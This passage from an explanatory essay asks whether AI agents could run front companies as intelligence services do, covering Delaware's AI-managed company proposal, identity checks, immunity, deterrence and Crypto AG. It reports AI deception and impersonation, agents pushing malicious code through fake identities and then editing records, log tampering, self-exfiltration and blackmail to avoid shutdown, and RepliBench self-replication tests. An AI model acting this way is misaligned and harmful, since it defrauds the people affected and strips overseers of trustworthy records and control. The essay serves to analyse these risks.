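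Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, thought the most likely outcome was an "overly generous liability shield", according to a Financial Times quotation in TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*. David Hoffman of the University of Pennsylvania worried about "outsourcing liability". Frank Burns, a Democratic state representative, told Delaware Public Media that the protection would encourage people to use riskier models. In October James Comer, the Republican chair of the US House oversight committee, demanded Delaware's documents on the plan. WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware's lack of transparency on AI-run companies* reported his concern that it could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless acts.

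Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, denies that this is the aim. "We're trying to define where exactly liability lands," she said, according to WHYY's *'Not putting brakes on'*. But the bill's main drafter, the corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told Spotlight Delaware that the liability shield would be a company's incentive to join the trial.

Zeberkiewicz also pointed out that any limited liability company protects its owners in this way, but ordinary companies have human managers, who can lose their jobs, reputations or liberty. Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), a law firm's survey of the debate, reports the critics' view that much of the deterrence in business comes from such personal consequences. If a company has no human managers but keeps limited liability, nobody is left to deter except a member who has little to lose beyond the capital.

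The critics Fasken describes also doubt the activity log, because the agent being supervised might be able to tamper with it. They cite incidents in 2026 in which AI agents manipulated records and audit logs. Griffith answers that an attorney would review the logs, but this helps only if the entries are accurate.

Money is part of the motive. Taxes and fees from companies bring in more than $2 billion, about a third of Delaware's budget, and Texas and Nevada have been drawing companies away. Patibanda-Sanchez told a public meeting that a new type of entity would hugely benefit the state's revenues. When the billionaire Mark Cuban wrote on X that some state should let anyone form a company using an AI agent, Governor Matt Meyer replied "On it!" His reply is a clear example of LoPucki's point about states competing for registrations.

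In Fortune, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argued that if the United States offers autonomous businesses no legal way to operate, they will move offshore and onto anonymous infrastructure. That may be right about people who want to automate a business and would rather do it legally. It applies less to AI-run fronts, because an AI that wanted secrecy would prefer an ordinary LLC to one whose name discloses an AI manager. The Delaware form matters more for another way a front could arise, in which an agent that Delaware has approved starts using the company for its own purposes.

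### Telling one AI agent from another

A court might have trouble working out which AI did the damage before it could decide who pays. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a user who lets an assistant speed up the home internet. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, which bring in agents built by other developers. Three months later the FBI visits the user because one of these programs has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the programs no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that authorised the connection.

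The problem of identifying AIs can be split in two. Thin identity means tying each thing an AI does to a responsible human. Thick identity means distinguishing one AI agent from another as a lasting unit with its own coherent goals, so that a penalty falls on the agent that misbehaved.

As a remedy, they propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. An act would legally count as the A-corp's only if it carried a digital certificate unique to that company. The human owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other AIs. Anyone harmed could then trace the certificate to the company and the company to its owner, who could be liable for harm that he or she could reasonably have prevented.

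Thick identity would have to emerge from competition. An AI needs money and computing power whatever its goals are, and the A-corp would hold both. A manager that shared control with an AI that had different goals would risk losing those resources, so it would have good reason to check another AI's goals first. A-corps that checked badly would run out of money. The survivors, on this argument, would each behave like a single agent with steady goals, and the threat of damages would deter them.

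The tracing part looks workable, if a state enforced it. The competition part is a prediction about a market that does not yet exist, and it requires AI managers to judge other AIs' goals, which human researchers still cannot do reliably. A certificate also identifies a company without showing whose purposes it serves, so an AI that had secretly taken over an A-corp would sign with the same certificate as before. The police could still question the human owner, but an AI with something to hide would have no reason to choose an A-corp. Arbel and colleagues expect voluntary adoption to fall short, and they discuss legal mandates.

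### The person the papers assume

A state's front company and an AI's could have identical documents. A registry normally issues a certificate of incorporation when it receives a properly signed form and a fee, and it has no particular reason to ask whether an intelligence service or a language model drafted the application.

A state-run front and an AI-run front would differ when something went wrong. The names on a CIA proprietary's papers might be stand-ins, but somebody at the agency had approved the company and could close it, cover its debts or speak privately to a tax auditor. The person named on an AI-run front's papers might be a hired helper who knew almost nothing, or a shopkeeper whose business the AI had taken over. A court could punish the helper for signing a false statement, which might deter the next helper but would not stop the AI. The helper might also be unable to tell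 investigators where the money had gone.

A company generally stays registered as long as somebody files its reports and pays its annual fee, and software can do both.

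## Can an AI show identity papers that survive a check?

A company's paperwork names people, and a bank, registry or supplier may eventually ask one of them to prove their identity. Software can enter a name on a form more easily than it can show that the name belongs to a real person.

The authority named on a forged document never issued it, so even a forgery that looks perfect fails when somebody asks the issuer to look up the number. A genuine document in a false name comes from the real passport office or registry, which has a matching entry on file, so the lookup succeeds. The passports Canada gave the six American diplomats in Tehran were genuine documents issued in the names of Canadians who did not exist.

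A government can also fill its own registers with the false person's other records, such as a birth, a school record or a driving licence, and confirm them when a foreign official asks. It cannot do this with another country's records, so a Russian officer who wants to pass as a Brazilian depends on Brazil's.

### Russian officers with Brazilian papers

In April 2022 the CIA told Brazil's Federal Police that a man flying to São Paulo was Sergey Cherkasov, an officer of Russian military intelligence. Dutch border officials had turned him away on his way to an internship at the International Criminal Court in the Netherlands. He was traveling on a Brazilian passport in the name of Victor Muller Ferreira. According to a New York Times investigation that the NZ Herald reprinted in 2025, he insisted to the police that he was Brazilian. His passport, voter registration card and certificate of military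 service were all authentic, and he had earned a graduate degree from Johns Hopkins University under the same name.

His birth certificate was authentic too, but the police could check its details. The mother it named was a real woman who had died four years after the supposed birth. Her family told the police that she had never had a child, and nobody could find the father.

The police then searched millions of birth, passport, driving and social security records, much of it by hand, for other "ghosts". These were adults with a valid birth certificate who had left no trace in Brazil until they suddenly began collecting documents. The search uncovered at least nine Russian officers. Foreign intelligence services compared the results with their own files and found some of the officers' real names.

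Two of the officers ran companies under their false names. Artem Shmyrev built a 3D-printing business in Rio de Janeiro whose clients included the television network Globo and the Brazilian military. Neither his girlfriend nor his colleagues suspected him, although he seemed to have more money than the business could bring in. Aleksandr Utekhin had a jewellery business that investigators think existed only to make his Brazilian identity more convincing. He paid for a spot on a television programme about successful entrepreneurs, but refused to go on camera and fed lines to an employee who appeared instead. When federal agents went to his shops, they found no trace of him or of the gold he had advertised.

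Russia had to get these invented people into registers it did not control. In PBS News' *How Russia used Brazil as a spy factory for global espionage*, a Times reporter says a weakness in Brazil's birth certificate system made the country attractive. NDTV's *Russian Spy Agency Might Have Planted Brazilian Birth Records 30 Years Ago* (2025) reports that Russian officers may have planted the records decades before anyone used them.

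An American university had accepted Cherkasov's papers, and they failed only after the CIA named him. But the false identities shared a pattern, so one exposed officer led the police to the rest. Cherkasov went to prison for using false documents. Most of the others had left Brazil before the police identified them, and Brazil circulated the photographs and fingerprints of several through Interpol.

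### Invented founders in New York and New Mexico

North Korean hackers have created front companies without state-issued papers. Reuters' *North Korean cyber spies created U.S. firms to dupe crypto developers* (2025) reported that they set up Blocknovas LLC in New Mexico and Softglide LLC in New York under invented names and addresses. The companies offered job interviews to cryptocurrency developers and infected the applicants' computers with malware. Silent Push, an American security firm, attributed the companies to a unit of North Korea's main foreign intelligence agency.

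Reuters could not find the people named in Blocknovas's registration papers. The address the company had given, in South Carolina, appeared on Google Maps as an empty lot. New Mexico officials said that the filing complied with state law and that "there would be no way our office would know its connection to North Korea".

North Korea can issue a passport to anyone, but a North Korean passport would have hurt the hackers' scheme here. They needed to convince job applicants for the length of a recruitment process, and Silent Push confirmed several victims. The FBI seized the Blocknovas website in April 2025. Silent Push called the case a rare example of North Korean hackers registering real companies in the United States, though the number that went unnoticed is unknown.

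### How often does anyone ask?

*Global Shell Games*, by the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman, tested whether corporate service providers, the firms that form companies for clients, ask for proof of identity. The researchers sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 providers in 182 countries, posing as 21 invented consultants who wanted a company for reasons of tax, liability and confidentiality and asked what identity documents they would need. Under international rules the providers should have asked for proof of identity, which the researchers took to mean a certified copy of a government photo document.

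The researchers assigned different versions of the email at random. The ordinary customer came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. One suspicious customer worked in government procurement in a country known for corruption, and another came from a country associated with terrorism and worked for a Muslim charity in Saudi Arabia.

Of the providers that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for none. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries. American firms did worse than those in other rich countries. Of those that replied, 41.5% asked for no documents, and only 10 of the 1,722 firms in the American sample asked for certified ones.

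Outside the American sample, providers ignored 58% of emails from the customer with apparent terrorist links, compared with 45% of the ordinary customer's. They offered him a company without requiring documents 5.4% of the time, compared with 8.7% for the ordinary customer. The customer who looked corrupt also got fewer replies, but 8.9% of his emails brought an offer that required no documents. Reminding providers of the rules did not make them more likely to comply, even when the email mentioned penalties.

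The experiment tested whether providers asked for documents but could not test whether they would have spotted a false one. Some providers might also have asked for more before filing anything.

*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compares this first round, from 2010–11, with a repeat in 2020–21 that used about 5,400 emails and a larger pool of firms. Many governments had tightened their rules on company ownership between the two rounds.

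| Provider's response | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refused the customer | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Asked for certified photo identification | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Asked for weaker identification | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Asked for no identification | 8.7% | 10.0% |

(The published figures for the second round add up to slightly more than 100%.)

Proper checks became rarer and refusals more common. In both rounds, about a fifth of the emails got one or the other, so a stranger's chances hardly changed. The two pools of firms differed, and the researchers call their comparison tentative. They note that the public registers of beneficial owners that spread in those years did not verify entries; the British register, for example, listed a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven.

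### The rules in 2026

Britain has since stopped accepting directors' identities without checks. Companies House (2025), the UK's company registry, announced that from 18 November 2025 the law would require anyone becoming a director of a new or existing company to verify their identity first. Existing directors had twelve months to comply, as did "people with significant control", the British term for most beneficial owners.

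Geary (2026), in *Millions of directors still unverified*, reports that only 55% of directors and 42% of people with significant control had verified their identity with Companies House by the end of June 2026. According to Knights' *Companies House extends the deadline for compulsory ID checks*, the registry postponed the next stage of the reform to finish this one, and aimed to begin a campaign against people who had not verified by the end of 2026. Linklaters' *Compulsory identity verification rollout to begin on 18 November 2025* lists groups that the first stage left for later, including companies that serve as directors.

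The United States, by contrast, has loosened its rules. Since March 2025, when the Treasury exempted companies formed in the country, only companies formed abroad that register to do business in an American state have had to report their owners. Banks still have to identify their customers under separate rules.

All of these rules assume a human at the end of the chain. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of technical standards and regulation, concludes that an AI agent takes its identity from the person or organisation it acts for. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) adds that an agent working through a shell company still depends on people, because the company needs human directors or beneficiaries.

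Xu proposes letting agents issue their own identities as cryptographic keys and build up a public record of good conduct. Such a key can prove that whoever signed a contract today also signed one last month. But a bank's rules require it to find out who the signer is, and the key doesn't show that.

### What AI agents have managed

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, published *RepliBench*, a set of tests for the abilities a model would need to copy itself across the internet and stay out of human control. Its 20 groups of tasks involve getting hold of the model's own weights, running them on new computers, obtaining money and compute, and keeping access to the new machines. In one task the model had to produce a photograph of a person and a matching identity card that would satisfy a simple, simulated online identity check.

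AISI tested seven leading models on 20 groups of tasks. The best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the groups. Every model failed the identity check completely, and many of the cards they produced were crude drawings. AISI concluded that models would face significant barriers in the ordinary financial system without human helpers. It also expected scores on the identity check to rise substantially, because better image generators had come out since the tests.

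Later evidence suggests that AI systems are getting better at passing identity checks, but it is thin. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, describes several of the RepliBench abilities as improving, though only in controlled, simplified environments. BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards* summarises the report as finding growing success at identity checks. It also says success rates on simplified self-replication tests in general rose from under 5% in 2023 to more than 60% by mid-2025.

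These results are old for this field, and a model of late 2026 may be able to produce a convincing picture of an identity card. But the task measures forgery, and a better picture helps only against a checker who looks at nothing else. A checker who consults the issuer would reject even a perfect forgery, because forging a document doesn't add an entry to the issuer's database.

Outside such tests, agents have used false names mainly where nobody asked for papers. Mona, the agent that manages Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, runs on Google's Gemini, according to AP's *The barista is human* (2026). PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona emailed the alcohol licensing department under an Andon Labs employee's name, reasoning that officials would respond faster to a human. After somebody told it to stop, it wrote again under another employee's name. Nextgov/FCW's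 *An AI opened a coffee shop in Stockholm and started hiring* (2026) gives the same sequence. Both employees were real, so a phone call to either would have exposed Mona, but officials do not usually call to confirm who sent an email.

Some Swedish services require BankID, an electronic identity that banks issue to individuals and that an AI agent cannot hold. The police service for outdoor seating permits did not require it. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of how its AI agent, Mona, applied there. The police sent back the first application, which included Mona's own sketch of a street it had never seen, but Mona eventually got the permit.

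In July 2026, an AI agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to press one of the project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes go in, to approve the code. The maintainer refused. This happened during a cyber security exercise that AISI ran 122 times with several models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) reports that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, and the attempt on the open-source project was the most serious case.

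When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. One agent left accounts behind with instructions for reusing them, which later agents followed.

AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that the exercise had no solution within the rules. *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (Axios, 2026) reports that the researchers were unsure when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. The incident is therefore poor evidence of how often agents would invent supporters for themselves in ordinary use, but it shows that one can do so without being told to.

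The fake identities failed because the maintainer looked at the code and rejected it, regardless of how many accounts supported it. Nobody had asked for identity papers. AISI called the margin narrow in several cases because it depended on people being alert.

### What only a state can do

An AI agent can pass a check that accepts a typed name, an email address or an unexamined picture of a document as easily as a criminal can. North Korea's hackers had a government behind them, but they registered their companies through the same kind of check. A criminal has the advantage when a check requires a live face or a visit in person, because he can appear himself, while an AI has to send somebody.

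A check against the issuer's records is much harder to pass. Criminals sometimes get genuine papers in false names from corrupt officials, but neither they nor an AI can do what a government does for its own officers, which is to keep the supporting records consistent for years and vouch for the identity when another country asks. A government can vouch only for its own registers, however, and outside them even Russia's officers could be exposed by a dead woman's relatives.

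A front company can usually pass an identity check more easily by hiring a real person with a genuine passport as its director than by inventing one. Britain's new rules should make it harder to register a company under an imaginary name, but they don't establish whose instructions a real director follows.

An agent that takes over an honest business may not face an identity check, because the owner has already passed one. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which 21.9% of organisations gave their AI agents separate identities. The others ran them on shared access codes or credentials meant for people, which can make it hard to tell afterwards whether the agent or an employee did something.

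An AI-run front could operate without a state's ability to create false identities, but only by relying on real people, whom the police can find and question.

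## Does diplomatic or legal protection cover a front, and what would an AI have instead?

Diplomatic immunity covers only people whom a government has openly named to the host country as its representatives. It doesn't cover the officers, staff or bank accounts of a front company, which is set up to hide the government's involvement.

The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations (1961), which almost every state has joined, sets the rules for diplomatic protection. Article 29 bars a host country from arresting or detaining a diplomat, and Article 31 gives diplomats immunity from its criminal courts and from most civil claims. An intelligence officer whom the embassy lists as a second secretary therefore can't be tried there for spying unless his own government waives his immunity. The host country can, under Article 9, declare him persona non grata at any time without giving a reason. His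 government must then recall him or end his work at the embassy.

Article 31 gives a diplomat no immunity from civil claims over commercial activity outside his official functions, and Article 42 forbids him to trade in the host country for personal profit. If he ran an import firm on the side, its creditors could sue him, although the police still could not arrest him.

An embassy's papers are inviolable wherever they are, and nobody may open its diplomatic bag. A front company has neither protection, so police can search its files and telephones with an ordinary warrant.

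These rules hold mostly because every government has diplomats abroad whom other governments could mistreat in return. Denza, in *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations*, calls those diplomats "in a sense hostages". She cites one striking exception, Iran's acquiescence in the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran, the crisis that led the CIA to invent its film company.

### When a state's company goes to court

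State immunity is a separate protection that shields a government from lawsuits in another country's courts. According to the Federal Judicial Center's guide for judges, *Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act* (2018), a foreign state is immune in the United States unless one of the Act's exceptions applies, such as the one for commerce. The legal scholar Jamshidi gives the example of a state-owned company that breaks a contract with a private firm. The firm can sue the company, and perhaps the state behind it.

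The commercial activity exception, in section 1605 of Title 28 of the U.S. Code, can extend to acts abroad that have a "direct effect in the United States". Courts decide whether an act is commercial by looking at what the government did, regardless of why. In 1992 the Supreme Court treated Argentina's sale of bonds as commercial even though Argentina was trying to manage a currency crisis. By the same test, a front that sells electronics is engaged in commerce even if it has a secret purpose.

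A government would also find it awkward to claim immunity for a front, because it would have to tell the court that it owned the company. The claim might still fail. In 2003 the Supreme Court ruled that a company counts as part of a foreign state only if the state directly owns most of the shares, so a front held through another company would not qualify. In 2023, in a case against a Turkish state-owned bank, the Court ruled that the Act gives no protection against criminal charges.

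The state behind the front is better protected than the front itself. A court can hold a government responsible for a separate company's acts only if it decides that those acts were really the government's. The Justice Department addressed this question in a brief to the Supreme Court about a suit against an Austrian railway. The traveller who sued had bought her rail pass from an American agent and was badly injured in Austria. In 2015 the court ruled against her because her claim rested on an accident abroad, so it did not settle the question.

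### What a state does for its fronts at home

A state can exempt its fronts from its own rules. Title 50 of the U.S. Code lets the CIA spend money without regard to the laws on government spending. For confidential spending, the only accounting required is a certificate signed by the director. The agency must notify congressional committees within 30 days of any "novel and significant" expenditure.

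A separate law covers companies run by U.S. military intelligence. Title 10 of the U.S. Code lets the Secretary of Defense authorise businesses that provide security for intelligence collection abroad, including new corporations with their own leases, licences and bank accounts. Congress has extended this power many times since 1991, and the power now covers businesses started by the end of 2028. Officials must coordinate each business beforehand with the director of the CIA, and also with the director of the FBI if it operates inside the United States.

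Because of that coordination, an FBI agent who came across such a company could learn from colleagues what it was. An AI-run front would have nobody in government to explain it to investigators.

The Secretary can waive only certain laws about running federal agencies, and only if obeying them would expose an operation. These laws include rules on hiring, buying and disclosing information, as well as trade restrictions that would reveal the government's role. Title 10 also requires that Americans be told of a company's intelligence purpose before they take an operational, managerial or supervisory job there. These provisions don't bind the country where the company trades.

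Governments can also keep secrets out of court. Five men sued Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary, claiming it had arranged the flights on which the CIA took them to be tortured. In 2010 an appeals court dismissed the case because hearing it could reveal state secrets. Jeppesen was an ordinary company, but a front could benefit in the same way.

Secrecy can also harm the people who help a state. In 1876 the Supreme Court refused to hear a claim for wages owed to a man who said he had spied for Abraham Lincoln, because a lawsuit would expose the secret contract. It applied the same rule in 2005 to a couple who said the CIA had promised to support them for life.

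A government can also disown someone who has worked for it. Edwin Wilson had run companies for the CIA and later for naval intelligence. At his trial for shipping explosives to Libya, he said he had still been working for the CIA. Prosecutors answered with a CIA affidavit denying it, and he spent about two decades in prison. In 2003 a judge threw out the conviction because the government had known the affidavit was false.

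### Retaliation, refuge and exchange

Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, in December 2018. American prosecutors said that she had misled a bank about Huawei's control of Skycom, a firm that did business in Iran. Meng had no diplomatic immunity, and Huawei says it is a private company. Nine days after her arrest, China detained two Canadians, Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor. Beijing denied any connection, but all three went home on the same day in September 2021.

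Officers under non-official cover can also hope for an exchange. On 27 June 2010 the FBI arrested ten people who had been working secretly for Russian intelligence, most of them under false identities. One was Andrey Bezrukov, who had lived near Boston as a Canadian consultant named Donald Heathfield and ran a firm that sold forecasting software to businesses. On 8 July all ten pleaded guilty to acting as unregistered agents of a foreign government. Prosecutors dropped the money-laundering charges against those who faced them, and the judge sentenced everyone to time served. The next day, twelve days after the arrests, the United States exchanged them at Vienna airport for four men held in Russia.

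Vicky Peláez, one of the ten, was a Peruvian-born American journalist who had worked under her own name. Her lawyer said that Russia had promised her free housing and $2,000 a month for life.

The exchange of 1 August 2024, at Ankara airport, took much longer to arrange. Artem Dultsev and Anna Dultseva had moved to Slovenia in 2017 with Argentine passports. He ran an IT company and she ran an online art gallery. Slovenian police arrested them in December 2022. On 31 July 2024 they pleaded guilty to spying, and a court sentenced them to the roughly 19 months they had already spent in custody. The next day they flew to Moscow with their two children. Russia recovered eight prisoners, including a man serving a life sentence for a murder in Berlin, while Russia and Belarus released sixteen.

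Both exchanges depended on Russia holding prisoners whom other governments wanted, and both took place only after the officers had lost their companies and their cover. Sergey Cherkasov, whom Brazil had jailed for using false papers, was left out of the 2024 exchange, even though Russia had requested his extradition as a supposed drug trafficker.

Hired helpers tend to fare worse than officers. Jan Marsalek, an executive at the German payments company Wirecard, fled as the company collapsed in 2020, and journalists later traced him to Moscow. British prosecutors said he had directed a group of Bulgarians in Britain who spied for Russia. In May 2025 a London court sentenced six of them to prison, the ringleader for more than ten years, while Marsalek remained at large.

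### What could the authorities reach in an AI-run front?

An AI-run front would have no government to hold prisoners on its behalf or offer its staff refuge. The company would be easy to attack, because a bank can freeze its accounts, a court can wind it up and police can search its premises. LoPucki worried that the algorithm running such a company could move to another one.

Money outside the banking system is harder to seize. But Pearson points out in the essay *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* (August 2026) that an AI still has to buy computing power, hardware and energy from people, who want money they can spend. The authorities can investigate those sellers even when they cannot follow the payments.

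A state front's headquarters keeps its files in another country, beyond the reach of a warrant. An AI that rented computers to run on would leave its instructions, messages and working notes with the provider, which a court can order to hand them over. Investigators might learn more about the AI's aims from these records than from an officer who refused to talk. They would first have to find the right provider, which could be in a country that did not cooperate.

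Pearson borrows the economist Shruti Rajagopalan's comparison of an unregistered AI agent to a ship without a flag. Under maritime law, a court can arrest and sell a ship even when nobody can find its owner, and other states treat a ship with no nationality as suspect. Similarly, computing providers could refuse any agent that could not present a registration. This would not stop an AI that ran on privately owned hardware, used stolen credentials, or took over an honest shopkeeper's registered agent.

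The AI's weights could be the most valuable thing for the authorities to reach. If the front's AI runs on its developer's servers, the developer can cut it off at once. If the weights are public or stolen, the authorities can seize only the copies they find.

The developer would have reasons to help. *Just Security's Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers, considers developers' risk of criminal charges low under current American law, but says it would be higher for one that ignored specific, repeated warnings of serious harm. It compares such a developer to a California woman whose dogs killed a neighbour after about 30 earlier incidents in which they had threatened people or other dogs or got out of control. The courts allowed a murder charge because she had known she was endangering lives. A developer that knew its model was running a dangerous front and didn't stop it could be in a similar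 position.

### Can the threat of punishment deter an AI?

In 2026 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed letting AI agents own and manage companies. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that an AI has no money to lose and no body to put in prison, so nothing can hold it to account. Milei replied that an AI that valued its survival or its resources could fear bankruptcy and confiscation.

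According to Pearson, Milei could be right only if the AI that did the harm still existed when the penalty arrived, cared about the money, and held it where a court could take it. Even an AI with no interest in wealth needs computing power to keep running, so a fine could still harm it. But a threat of damages stops working once the damages exceed what the company owns, and an AI that could abandon the company would lose even less. Pearson concludes that financial penalties might make a mostly well-behaved AI more careful but probably would not restrain a malicious one.

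Prison deters states less than people imply when they argue that an AI cannot be deterred because it cannot go to prison. The threat of prison may frighten an intelligence officer, but the officials who sent him stay at home. Russia was still able to install the Dultsevs in Slovenia seven years after the 2010 arrests.

An AI's developer can also switch it off, retrain it or delete it without a charge or a trial. A developer that found one copy of its model running a front could change the model that all its customers use, whereas a government that catches a Russian officer can jail or expel him but cannot change the loyalties of his colleagues in Moscow.

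The threat of removal might make a misaligned AI hide more carefully instead of deterring it, though. In tests that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published in late 2024, models that learned of plans to replace them sometimes tried to copy their own weights elsewhere or overwrite the new model. In a 2025 test by Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal an engineer's affair to avoid a shutdown. These are old models in contrived situations, and Anthropic had deliberately left Claude only two options, blackmail or acceptance. Pearson thinks people threatened with death generally obey if obeying will save them, but do almost anything to escape if they have already broken the rule. An AI running a secret company would already have broken the rule.

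Repeated shutdowns might also leave behind the AIs that are best at escaping notice, much as antibiotics leave behind resistant bacteria. Pearson's analogy assumes that some AIs escape and keep copying themselves, so it doesn't apply to an AI confined to its developer's servers. There, the harder problem is noticing the front at all. In 2026, agents inside developers' own systems coordinated in secret for weeks.

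### The people left to face the law

A human helper lacks the developer's choices and is more exposed to the courts than the AI is. According to Just Security, using AI does not reduce a person's own criminal liability. Someone who knowingly signs a false form or lies to a bank has personally committed the offence.

Someone who only sold goods or services to the front would usually not be criminally liable, because liability for helping with a crime generally requires intending the crime to succeed. Just Security contrasts two American cases. Prosecutors dropped charges against the delivery company FedEx, which had carried parcels for illegal online pharmacies as it did for any other customer. Managers of the website Backpage went to trial and lost. Its staff had edited prostitution advertisements to disguise what they offered, and coached advertisers to reword their own so that moderators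 would accept them. A landlord or web designer for an AI-run front would be more like FedEx, while a nominee who made up answers to a bank's questions would be more like Backpage.

Prosecutors might have trouble charging the AI's human helper with conspiracy, which requires an agreement, because nobody has established that a person can conspire with software. The helper could still face charges for fraud or false statements. Defendants often get shorter sentences by testifying against whoever gave them orders. This helper could hand over messages, but there might be no more senior person to convict, and a judge could see the helper as the most culpable human in the case.

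Victims could also sue the helper. Pearson describes a person of modest means who opens an account for an AI and then cannot pay the people the AI has harmed. The victims get little, and the helper has nobody to sue in turn.

A state can offer its recruits more protection than an AI can, though it can't guarantee it. Courts won't enforce its promises, and the Bulgarians who worked for Marsalek went to prison. But when Russia brings its officers home, other recruits can see that it sometimes keeps its word. An AI has no such record, and its promise to pay a helper's legal fees or support a family would be worthless if the authorities froze its accounts or its developer switched it off.

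Christina Chapman took work from the North Korean programmers with no prospect of rescue, so an AI could probably find people willing to do the same. Most of them would need the money badly or not understand the risk, and they would have strong reasons to cooperate with the police once caught. Unwitting staff would be easier to recruit because they would not know to ask for extra pay to cover the risk.

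## Can an AI wait for years, as an intelligence service does?

An intelligence service can promise a recruit a pension because it expects to exist in twenty years, and it plans its front companies on the same assumption.

An intelligence service can wait for years because it is willing to delay a reward, can sustain a plan while staff and technology change, and either survives long enough to benefit or passes the plan to successors who want the same result. An AI could have one of these traits and lack the others.

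### Crypto AG, 1951 to 2018

Crypto AG, the Swiss cipher-machine maker that the CIA secretly owned, is the best-documented front that needed all three. *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, a February 2020 Washington Post investigation reprinted in the Daily Herald, draws on internal histories by the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service.

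The Americans took 19 years to become owners of the company. In 1951 its founder, Boris Hagelin, made a handshake deal with the American cryptologist William Friedman to sell his best machines only to countries that Washington approved. In 1959 the CIA nearly bought him out, according to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*. Accountants valued the firm at less than the expected $2 million, and the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking service, pulled out. The CIA settled for a licensing agreement.

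In June 1970 the CIA and the BND finally bought the company in equal shares, for about $5.75 million according to the Post or about $7 million according to Crypto Museum. Their representatives signed the agreement in Munich, according to DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020). A Liechtenstein law firm and a chain of trustees concealed the new owners. Only one member of the new board, the managing director, knew of the CIA's involvement.

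Crypto's electronic machines scrambled messages with a long stream of characters that looked random. The NSA designed its models so that the stream repeated itself often enough for the agency's computers to find the pattern. Friendly governments received secure versions. The NSA still had to intercept messages, but it could sometimes decode in seconds messages that might otherwise have taken months. At times in the 1980s, about 40% of the foreign government messages it decoded came from Crypto machines.

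Keeping the operation going took constant work, mostly because almost nobody at the factory knew about it. Crypto's engineers kept finding the weaknesses and repairing them. In 1977 the chief executive dismissed Peter Frutiger, the head of research, after the NSA found that it could no longer read Syrian messages. (Frutiger said in 2020 that he had known the secret and had left for reasons of conscience.) A year later the company hired Mengia Caflisch, an engineer whom NSA officials considered "too bright to remain unwitting". She designed an algorithm so strong that the company had to put the weak one back partway through production, and it sold the 50 machines that had the strong algorithm to banks.

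The owners needed somebody who could defend the weak designs to experts. A new research chief could not cope with the secrecy, began drinking heavily and lost the job. In 1979 the owners recruited Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematics professor, who spent about 15 years designing weaknesses that were harder to notice. After the Falklands War, Argentine officials suspected that their machines were compromised. Widman flew to Buenos Aires and told them that the NSA had probably broken an outdated speech scrambler but that their main Crypto machine was unbreakable, and they kept buying.

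The owners also disagreed about what the company was for. CIA officers thought the BND cared too much about profit and kept reminding the Germans that this was an intelligence operation. The Germans objected when the Americans wanted to sell weak machines to NATO allies such as Spain and Italy.

Friedman died in 1969 and Hagelin in 1983, and four chief executives ran the company between 1970 and 2001. The operation survived these changes. It came closest to ending when one of its owners, the BND, decided to leave. In 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto salesman who did not know the secret, and held him for nine months until the company paid $1 million, which the BND supplied. He came home suspicious and talked to the press. By then Germany had reunified, and its government feared a scandal with its European partners. In 1993 the BND agreed to sell its half to the CIA for about $17 million.

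The company could no longer cover its costs, but the CIA kept running it alone and sold its assets in 2018. Reporters revealed two years later that the CIA had owned it.

Switzerland's foreign intelligence service also knew, and guarded the secret so closely that the first director of its successor did not inherit it. According to GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the report of the parliamentary committee that oversees Swiss intelligence, the service learned in autumn 1993 that foreign agencies owned the company. With American consent, it later gained reliable access to the knowledge it needed to break the machines. It told no defence minister before the one in office in 2020. Federal police investigated the ownership in 1994 and 1995 but had to stop without an answer. The successor's first director learned the secret some years after taking office and refused to deal with it. Parliament concluded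 that the Swiss government "carries some of the responsibility" for the company's exports, according to The Local (2020).

Crypto AG lasted far longer than most fronts, and the people who ran it wrote its histories, which describe a triumph. GPDel considered the CIA's history genuine but found errors in what it said about Switzerland. Still, the outline is well supported. As people left, at least one owner always wanted the intelligence enough to find and pay replacements.

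### How long a task can an AI finish?

The most widely used measure of how long a task an AI can complete is METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled people to do a set of mostly software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* explains that METR averages the times of the people who succeeded, and that the models have no time limit, so they fail only by submitting a wrong answer.

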